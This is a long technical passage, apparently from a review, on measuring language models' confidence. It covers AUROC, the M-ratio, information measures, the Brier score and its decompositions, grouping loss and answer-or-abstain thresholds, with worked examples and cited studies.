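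Discrimination also depends on how models are asked about their confidence. Twenty of the models had also taken a different test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Their AUROC on that test had a rank correlation of zero with their AUROC on MMLU.

### Correcting for accuracy

AUROC can rise simply because a model stops making some high-confidence errors. It was 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.771 for the newer Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli took the 321 questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 and found that the newer one answered 83% of them correctly. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's. Claude Opus, by contrast, became better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence. Between versions 4.1 and 4.5, its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, but the newer version corrected only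 35% of 80 such errors. On the remaining errors, average confidence fell from 89 to 81.

Accuracy limits discrimination even for someone who judges their own answers as well as possible. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses on every two-way question. Half of the guesses are right by luck, and the person cannot tell which ones, however much they introspect.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of two-way decisions, makes this limit precise. Take one of the tasks that Servajean and Servajean gave to language models, deciding whether someone has deleted the word "the" from a sentence. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence for a deletion. Across intact sentences, the evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Across altered sentences, it follows the same distribution shifted upwards by a distance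 called d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the easier the task. Researchers estimate it from the answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the observer calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that the observer calls altered. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations.

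An ideal observer answers "altered" when the evidence is above the midpoint between the two distributions, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from that midpoint. With d′ = 1, this observer is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66. With d′ = 2, the figures are 84% and 0.80. The observer uses all the available evidence in both cases, so the difference in AUROC comes only from the difficulty of the task.

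Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency, which is how well an observer's confidence separates right from wrong answers given their performance on the task. If an unbiased observer has a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.66, meta-d′ is about 1 and the M-ratio is about 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 is ideal for an observer who rates confidence using only the evidence behind the answer, but the ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives before the rating.

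Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models looked for deleted words and judged whether sentences were positive or negative and whether they came from speech or writing, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models lost some of the evidence behind their answers when they rated their confidence. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, which suggests that AUROC mostly reflected how easy each task was for each model. DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

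The correction is imperfect. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from human experiments and found that many depend strongly on task performance. Rahnev also cites work by Guggenmos in which even the M-ratio correlated with d′ across participants.

### Questions without a two-way choice

The M-ratio does not work for open-ended questions. A model that answers "What is the capital of Australia?" is not choosing between two alternatives, so there are no hits and false alarms from which to calculate d′. Researchers can still calculate it by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and high or low confidence as the response. For signal B, the hit rate is then 0.75 and the false-alarm rate 0.125, which gives a d′ of 0.67 + 1.15 = 1.82. But these rates already describe how well confidence separates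 right answers from wrong ones, so meta-d′ is also 1.82 and the ratio is 1, as it would be for a much weaker signal.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) makes this objection to an earlier version of the same study, which used the M-ratio for open-ended questions. The objection also applies to Dai and Wang, who calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness, so their M-ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 do not measure efficiency in Fleming and Lau's sense. Their main finding, that models do better on a 0–20 confidence scale than on a 0–100 one, depends less on the ratio, because meta-d′ itself was higher on the shorter scale for every model.

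For open-ended questions, Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*:

normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when only the overall accuracy p is known. In bits, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I(correct; confidence) / H(correct) is 0 if confidence provides no information about correctness and 1 if knowing the confidence is enough to determine whether the answer is right.

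In signal B, accuracy is 0.60 and the entropy is 0.971 bits. The remaining entropy is 0.469 bits among answers marked 0.99, 90% of which are right, and 0.881 bits among those marked 0.80, 30% of which are right. The average is 0.675 bits, so confidence removes 0.296 bits, or 30% of the original uncertainty, compared with none in signal A.

This measure, like AUROC, is unaffected by overconfidence. It ignores the order of the confidence values, so a model that was consistently more confident when wrong could score well. Dividing confidence into finer groups tends to raise the score, and small samples inflate it by chance. Dayan and Cacioli both estimate how much of the score is due to chance by shuffling the confidence values among the answers.

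Dividing by the entropy corrects for the base rate but not for how much evidence the model has. Dayan calculates that an ideal observer with d′ = 1 gains 0.052 bits out of an entropy of 0.89 bits, a normalized value of about 0.06, even though its M-ratio is 1. A low value can therefore reflect a hard task rather than poor use of the evidence. Dayan also proposes dividing by the information an ideal observer would have, but that requires d′, which isn't available for open-ended questions.

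### Four models and 224,000 answers

Cacioli applied the measure to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions, at seven temperatures (settings for how random a model's word choices are). This gave 224,000 answers in total. Confidence was token confidence, the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. The corrected results at a temperature of 1 are as follows:

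| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Normalized information, TriviaQA | Normalized information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.478 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.560 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the most accurate model had the least informative confidence, and the least accurate model had the most informative. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80, but with only four models, a random ordering would give a value at least that negative one time in six. On Natural Questions, the correlation was zero. Mistral's confidence was the least informative there, although Cacioli writes that Gemma-2's was the least informative on both datasets.

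Normalized information ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both question sets. That order also matched how much accuracy each model gained on TriviaQA by withholding the less confident half of its answers. Varying the temperature gives better evidence that accuracy and discrimination can change separately. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy fell, but normalized information varied by less than 0.03 for three of the four models.

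### The grader's mistakes

An earlier version of the study found a perfect inverse ranking, in which the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. This result came largely from the grading software, which accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or was very similar to it as a string of characters. It would accept "Canberra" but reject "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Cacioli compared the software's marks with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models write much longer answers than others.

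The corrected grader also accepts answers that contain a listed answer, which raised its agreement with the human judges from 0.76 to 0.86. With this grader, the perfect inverse ranking disappeared. Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 0.427 to 0.560, and its normalized information fell from 0.328 (the highest of the four) to 0.206 (the third highest).

If a grader missed correct answers at random, AUROC would move towards 0.5, because answers that deserved high confidence would count as wrong. Missing half of the correct answers in signal B would lower its AUROC from 0.81 to about 0.68. But the grader's errors raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.855. The correct answers the grader missed must have tended to have lower token confidence than those it recognized, which made confidence look more informative than it was.

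*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) noted that similar software missed 30.1% of correct answers, but argued that this did not affect relative comparisons because the same questions produce the same long answers at every temperature. That argument does not cover comparisons between models with different miss rates. The paper concluded that Mistral discriminated better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the corrected marks show the reverse. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) had already cited the "fully inverted rankings" as a finding.

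Every measure of discrimination depends on the grader's marks, so anyone comparing models needs to check the grader's error rate for each model. The correction is also incomplete, as a further check across seven models found that 18.4% of the answers the new grader rejected were correct. This rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

Multiple-choice questions make grading easier, but software can still misread a model's stated confidence. In the first version of the *Atlas*, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530, which Cacioli described as a distinct kind of failure. But the software had found no confidence value in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and had filled in 50 each time. On the 518 usable responses, which are not a random sample of the questions, AUROC was 0.800.

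## How does the Brier score combine calibration and discrimination?

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A model that reported a confidence of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would score 0, and a model that always reported 0.5 would score 0.25 regardless of its accuracy. The score is named after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950 for weather forecasts.

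In signal A, every answer has a confidence of 0.60, so each right answer scores 0.4² = 0.16 and each wrong one scores 0.6² = 0.36. With 60 right and 40 wrong, the average is 0.24. Signal B averages 0.279, mostly because its 35 wrong answers at 0.80 score 0.64 each. Signal B therefore gets a worse score than the constant signal A, even though it helps a reader find the errors, and splitting the score into parts shows why.

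### Why the errors are squared

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove this by completing the square. The second part doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only if q = p, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

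Expected absolute error, unlike the expected Brier score, is not lowest when a model states the true probability that its answer is correct. If that probability is 0.7, a model that states 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one that states 1 has an expected error of 0.30. Absolute error therefore rewards claiming certainty whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same exaggeration raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

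A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't require any discrimination, as signal A showed. The Brier score does reward discrimination. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.15 if it reports those chances instead of always reporting 0.6.

The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. One wrong answer at 100% makes the average infinite, which is awkward for models that write "100%" on most questions. The same answer gets a Brier score of 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten's complaint that the logarithmic score treats such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

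They also interpret the Brier score as a user's average loss. The user accepts only answers with confidence above a threshold t, and loses 2t by accepting a wrong answer and 2(1 − t) by rejecting a right one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss equals the Brier score. For a wrong answer given with confidence 0.80, the user loses 2t at every threshold below 0.80 and nothing at higher thresholds, so the average loss is 0.80² = 0.64.

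### Murphy's three terms

To split the score, group the answers by stated confidence. Group k has n_k answers with confidence p_k, of which a fraction o_k is right, and the base rate is ō. The identity above also holds for averages within a group, with o_k as the probability of being right, so the average squared error in group k is

(p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

The first part is the squared calibration gap. Its average over all answers is the reliability term. The second part is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them:

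ō(1 − ō) = Σ (n_k/N) o_k(1 − o_k) + Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)²

The left side is the uncertainty term and the last sum is the resolution term. The average variance within groups is therefore uncertainty minus resolution, which gives Murphy's decomposition of 1973:

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

or, in words, reliability − resolution + uncertainty. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives it in the same two steps and credits the first to Sanders, whose work on subjective forecasts appeared ten years before Murphy's.

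The name "reliability" is misleading because the term measures miscalibration. A reliability of 0 is perfect, and a high value means the stated confidence is unreliable. Higher resolution, by contrast, is better, and the formula subtracts it.

The terms for the two signals are as follows:

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
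| B | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.24 | 0.279 |
| B, recalibrated to 0.90 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.24 | 0.150 |

Separating right answers from wrong ones improves signal B's Brier score by 0.090, but overconfidence worsens it by 0.129. Recalibration removes only the overconfidence penalty, so B goes from scoring worse than A to scoring much better.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) shows how to calculate the terms from three Brier scores, without the sums. Reliability is the score of the stated confidence minus the score after recalibration (0.279 − 0.150 for signal B). Uncertainty is the score of a constant confidence equal to the base rate (0.240). Resolution is uncertainty minus the score after recalibration (0.240 − 0.150).

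Real models can behave like signal B. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two reasoning models answer 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, ten times per question. On one set, EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.81, almost the same as signal B's. Its Brier score was 0.455, more than twice the 0.207 that a constant confidence equal to the base rate would have scored. Reliability was 0.297 and resolution 0.040, so ideal recalibration would have lowered the score to about 0.17.

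### The score depends on accuracy

The uncertainty term can make Brier scores hard to compare between models. The term is the same for all models when they forecast the same outside events, as in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). But when models rate their own answers, the term depends on each model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.90 scores 0.09. This is better than the recalibrated signal B's score, even though the model's constant confidence can't help a reader tell which answers to trust.

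A Brier score should be reported with its uncertainty term, which is the score a constant forecast equal to the base rate would get. Xi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from Qwen's internal activations whether an answer is right. On SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, the probe scored 0.076, which is worse than the constant's 0.061. The constant's score was that low because Qwen got only 6.6% of the answers right. On EntityQuestions, the probe scored 0.097, far better than the constant's 0.196, even though its Brier score was worse than on SimpleQA.

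### Resolution and AUROC

Resolution and AUROC both reward separation, but they can disagree. Suppose a signal C gives the higher of its two values to 75 answers, 60 of them right, and the lower value to 25 answers, all wrong. Its AUROC is 0.8125, exactly the same as signal B's. But its resolution is

0.75 × (0.80 − 0.60)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.12

compared with 0.09 for B. Resolution squares the distance from the base rate, so it gives much weight to a group whose answers are all wrong. If one of the 25 wrong answers moves to the higher value, C's AUROC falls to 0.80, below B's, while its resolution is still 0.114.

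*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that the two kinds of measure can rank forecasts differently, but are related for calibrated forecasts whose ROC curves don't cross. The curves of B and C cross. B is better for a user who wants to accept few wrong answers, and C is better for a user who doesn't want to reject any right ones.

Resolution also doesn't depend on whether confidence is higher for right answers or for wrong ones. Prati and Johari give the example of a forecaster who always states the opposite of what happens. A model with a confidence of 0 on every right answer and 1 on every wrong one has the highest possible resolution, equal to the uncertainty term, because its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0. Its reliability term is 1, so its Brier score is also 1, the worst possible.

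Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that Murphy's split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty works for every strictly proper score. For the logarithmic score, uncertainty is the entropy of correctness and resolution is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. The normalized information that Cacioli used to compare four models is therefore the logarithmic score's resolution divided by its uncertainty. Signal B's resolution is 30% of the uncertainty under the logarithmic score and 37.5% (0.09 out of 0.24) under the Brier score.

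Bröcker also proves that a better informed forecaster never has lower resolution. One signal has at least as much resolution as another if someone who sees only the first could reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second by adding random noise. Neither B nor C can be reproduced from the other in this way, so two measures can rank them differently.

### When the terms don't add up

Murphy's formula is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence, but usually not when answers are grouped into bins. If signal B's answers are sorted into five equal-width bins that include their lower edge, 0.80 and 0.99 both fall in the top bin. The average confidence in that bin is 0.895 and the fraction right is 0.60, so reliability is 0.295² = 0.087 and resolution is 0. Adding the uncertainty of 0.24 gives 0.327, but the Brier score is still 0.279.

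In 2008, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC

WBV is the within-bin variance, the average squared distance of each confidence from the mean confidence in its bin. WBC is twice the within-bin covariance, which is positive if the more confident answers in a bin are right more often. In the example, WBV is 0.095² = 0.009 and WBC is 2 × 0.095 × 0.30 = 0.057. The five terms add up to 0.279.

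The covariance matters more here because B's discrimination is now within the bin, where the resolution term doesn't measure it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding WBC to resolution and subtracting WBV, which gives a "generalized resolution" that changes less with the number of bins. For signal B in one bin, this is 0.048, up from 0 but only about half of the true 0.090. In their example of 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the sum of the three usual terms exceeded the true score by up to 25% when they used few bins.

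Studies of language models sometimes attribute the whole gap to within-bin variance. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* attributes it to dispersion within bins, and Xi and colleagues attribute gaps of 0.003 to 0.006 to within-bin variance. However, the terms Xi and colleagues published imply larger gaps. For Qwen's verbalized confidence on Natural Questions, the terms give 0.207 − 0.023 + 0.249 = 0.433, but the Brier score was 0.416, which is 0.017 lower. Variance alone would make the Brier score higher than the sum, so the within-bin covariance probably had a larger effect. That would mean Qwen's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than a resolution of 0.023 suggests.

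Removing the bins doesn't solve the problem if every confidence value is different, as token confidences often are. Each answer then forms its own group, in which the fraction correct is either 0 or 1. Resolution therefore reaches its maximum, which is equal to uncertainty, and reliability equals the whole Brier score, no matter how good the signal is.

### An alternative without bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use the data to determine the groups. Their method, CORP, uses isotonic regression. It starts with one group for each confidence value, in increasing order, and merges two neighboring groups whenever the one with higher confidence has a lower fraction of correct answers. It stops when the fraction never falls as confidence rises. The fraction of correct answers in each final group is the recalibrated confidence.

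CORP then takes the same differences between Brier scores as Siegert does and calls the terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. They combine to give exactly the Brier score, and miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative. For signals A and B, the terms equal Murphy's because accuracy rises with confidence. The reversed forecaster had maximal resolution but has a discrimination of 0, because the algorithm merges all the answers into one group.

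One of the rain forecasts in the 2020 paper is a natural signal B. It comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system is among the best in the world, and concerns the city of Niamey in Niger during one rainy season:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre, as issued | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
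| Reference forecast from past rainfall | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European Centre's forecast had a worse Brier score than the reference forecast, and a worse one than always forecasting the base rate would have had, although it discriminated better than the reference. The data covered only 86 days, so these differences are uncertain. Reliability diagrams can also change greatly with the number of bins. For a fourth forecast in the same data, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different.

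Like the monotonic sweep, CORP assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. In the earlier example of cancelling errors, 65% of 100 answers at 0.55 were right, but only 49% of 100 answers at 0.59. Murphy's formula gives a reliability of 0.0100 and a resolution of 0.0064, while CORP merges the two groups and gives a miscalibration of 0.0036 and a discrimination of zero. Prati and Johari prove that CORP's isotonic terms are never larger than Murphy's. Merging the groups is appropriate if the drop from 65% to 49% is due to chance, but it understates the miscalibration if the drop is real. CORP also fits and measures on the same answers, so chance differences in small samples can raise both terms. V-ECE avoids this problem by using held-out data.

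### Differences that a shared confidence hides

Answers with the same confidence can have very different chances of being right, and none of Murphy's three terms measures this separately. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated for this group. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of people in the other half. Grouping loss measures this variation. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same confidence, averaged over all cases.

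With this term, the Brier score has another decomposition:

Brier score = miscalibration + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss is the loss that remains when the forecast for each case equals its true probability. Miscalibration is Murphy's reliability term, and the other two terms add up to his uncertainty term minus his resolution term.

Suppose that the 50 answers that signal B rates 0.99 each have a true probability of 0.90 of being right, and the other 50 each have a true probability of 0.30. The irreducible loss is 0.15 for both signals. Signal A rates all 100 answers 0.60, so its grouping loss is 0.3² = 0.09. Signal B has no grouping loss, and its resolution is higher than A's by the same 0.09 because it separates the two sets of answers that A rates alike.

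Recalibration can't reduce grouping loss, just as it couldn't improve signal A. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) explain in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that reducing grouping loss requires a score that retains more information about each case.

They also point out that the irreducible part depends on what one can observe. This matters especially for language models. To someone who has the answer key, the true probability that an answer is correct is either 0 or 1, so the irreducible loss is zero. To someone who knows only the topic, that probability might be 0.7. A figure for grouping loss therefore means little unless the researchers say which information they used.

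The Brier score alone can't show how much of the loss is avoidable. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a classifier with a score of 0.15, the same as the recalibrated signal B, could have the best possible probabilities or poor ones. They estimate a lower bound on grouping loss by dividing cases with similar confidence into regions according to their features and measuring how much the fraction correct differs between regions. Cases in the same bin can differ slightly in confidence, which adds to these differences, so they subtract an estimate of that effect.

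In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and calculated confidence from how well each answer agreed with other sampled answers. The reliability curve was close to the diagonal for the whole group and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but calibration was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

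The estimated grouping loss was nevertheless only 0.002, compared with a Brier score of 0.114. The estimate is a lower bound and an average over everyone in the test, so a small value does not rule out a serious problem for some groups. These figures also seem to be on a different scale from the others in this section. Some researchers add the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", which doubles every Brier score, and Chen and colleagues report one score of 1.61, above the usual maximum of 1.

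### Three signals from five small models

The decomposition changes the conclusion of the study that compared verbalized confidence, a signal from inside the model and agreement among sampled answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six kinds of task. These were three sets of factual questions (on popular subjects, on obscure subjects and from SimpleQA) and three sets of mathematics problems at different levels. Each of the 30 model-task combinations had 500 questions, 100 of them for the final test. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and pass criteria before seeing the results.

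For verbalized confidence, the models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers assigned each label a fixed probability. To measure agreement, they had each model answer every question ten times. The internal signal came from a probe that read the model's state before the model began to answer. The researchers trained this probe to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, whereas Xi and colleagues' probe learned to predict whether an answer was right.

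All three signals were available for 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations. The models got 28.15% of these right, so the uncertainty term is 0.202:

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

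Verbalized confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Agreement's ECE was almost twice as high, but squaring makes small calibration gaps very small, so its worse reliability added only 0.006 to its Brier score, while its better resolution lowered it by 0.032. Compared with always reporting the base rate, agreement lowered the score by 28% and verbalized confidence by 15%. In each row, the three terms combine to within about 0.001 of the Brier score, so binning does not explain the result.

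Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because its values clustered near the base rate. In 9 of the 10 combinations of model and task, they never went above 0.50. A user would not have seen these values, because the researchers had calibrated the verbal scores separately for each combination before comparing them. When the same models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. The low ECE therefore reflects the calibration step more than the models' own estimates of their accuracy.

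Because calibration was done separately, the resolution of 0.032 may also overstate how well the models' labels separated right answers from wrong ones within a task. If a model chose the same label for every question in a task, calibration would turn that label into the model's accuracy on the task. Pooling the tasks would then produce some resolution because accuracy differs between them, even though the label did not distinguish between answers within a task. One sign of this effect is that the correlation between the verbal and internal signals rose from only 0.09 before calibration to 0.83 after it. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

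The study covers one family of models, and the largest is much smaller than current leading systems, so the results may not hold for larger models. Agreement has a lower Brier score, but it needs ten answers to each question, which take about ten times as much computation as one.

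## When does calibration matter, and when does discrimination?

Discrimination limits how much a user can gain from a model's confidence scores. Calibration determines whether a user who takes the scores at face value achieves that gain. A user who can choose a cutoff based on past answers needs only discrimination.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and passing earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

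p − k(1 − p)

points. This is more than 0 when p > k/(1 + k), so that fraction is the threshold for answering, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* With k = 2 the threshold is 2/3, and with k = 9 it is 0.9.

The same rule appears in other forms. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a threshold t in the test prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is k written in terms of t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. These are the same scores divided by 1 + k, so the best choice is unchanged.

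With k = 2, a user of signal A sees a confidence of 0.60 on every answer, passes on all 100 and scores 0. Signal B's two values, 0.99 and 0.80, are both above the 2/3 threshold for answering, so its user gives every answer and scores 60 − 80 = −20. Recalibration changes the values to 0.90 and 0.30, so the user gives only the first 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and scores 45 − 10 = 35. Recalibration gains B's user 55 points but A's user none, because A's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

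The table shows the earnings for other penalties. It includes signal C from the discussion of resolution, which separates 75 answers (60 right) from 25 that are all wrong.

| Penalty k | Threshold | A | B as stated | B recalibrated | C recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | −20 | 35 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | −55 | 0 | 0 |

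Miscalibration matters only when the threshold lies between the stated confidence and the actual accuracy. With k = 5, the threshold of 0.83 separates B's two groups before and after recalibration, so B's overconfidence does no harm. With k = 20, the threshold lies between the better group's accuracy of 0.90 and its stated confidence of 0.99, so the user wrongly trusts that group.

B and C have the same AUROC, but C earns more when k is below 1.5 and B earns more when k is between 1.5 and 9.

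### When ranking is enough

A user with k = 2 and a graded record of past answers would notice that only 30% of the answers marked 0.80 were right. The user could then earn the full 35 points with any cutoff between 0.80 and 0.99, without changing B's numbers. Choosing the best cutoff for a miscalibrated score amounts to recalibrating it, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, citing earlier work. Unlike recalibrated scores, though, a tuned cutoff suits only one penalty.

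Ranking is also enough for a user who can check only a fixed number of answers. An editor with time to check 50 of 100 answers should start with the least confident ones. The editor never compares a score with a threshold, so calibration doesn't matter.

Calibration matters for estimating totals, and discrimination doesn't. Signal A's scores add up to 60, the number of right answers. Signal B's add up to 89.5, which would lead a user to expect about 10 errors instead of 40. Suppose the user could instead give the whole batch of questions to a colleague who is right 70% of the time. A user relying on A would correctly choose the colleague, while one relying on B would wrongly choose the model.

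### Thresholds applied by models and from outside

A model could also apply the threshold itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a mistake, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and let them answer or abstain. The models rarely abstained, however high the penalty. The researchers then applied the correct threshold to the models' verbalized confidence.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average payoff of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale that makes different penalties comparable, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.517 to −0.169 and GPT-5 nano's from −0.688 to −0.004. Every model still scored below 0, the score for passing on every question. Their confidence was too high for the threshold to filter out enough errors, as with signal B at k = 2.

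Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how much recalibration improves models' decisions about when to answer and when to abstain. The study used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 500 factual questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining 0.75, which was also the confidence threshold for answering. When the models answered only if P(True) exceeded 0.75, they earned an average of 0.650, less than if they had always abstained. Recalibrating P(True) raised the average to 0.762. Answering exactly the questions that the models got right would have earned 0.869, so recalibration achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain over always abstaining.

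Moon fitted and tested the recalibration on graded answers to separate parts of the same question set. When the recalibration was fitted on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, another factual question set, the result at 0.75 was again worse than always abstaining.

Moon's models hardly responded to the threshold when it was merely stated in the prompt. Adding one line telling them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. So a model may abstain often without taking its chance of being right into account.

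Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Servajean and Servajean found that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 answered less readily when the prompt described answering as risky. Moon also cites experiments in which a model's confidence predicted whether it abstained.

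### Risk and coverage

A user who hasn't chosen a threshold can compare all the options on a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions for which the user accepts the model's answer, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered. For signal B, the risk is 0.10 at a coverage of 0.5 and 0.40 at full coverage. The accuracy–rejection curve shows the same information by plotting accuracy on the accepted answers against the share of answers rejected.

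The curve shows how many right answers a user must discard to reach a low error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example with a well-calibrated signal that discriminates only moderately. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the user has to discard more than half of the right answers.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N answers without ties:

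AURC = (1/N) Σ R_i

Here R_i is the share of wrong answers among the i most confident ones. AURC is the expected error rate when coverage is picked at random, so lower is better. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC) is 1 − AURC if both use the same conventions.

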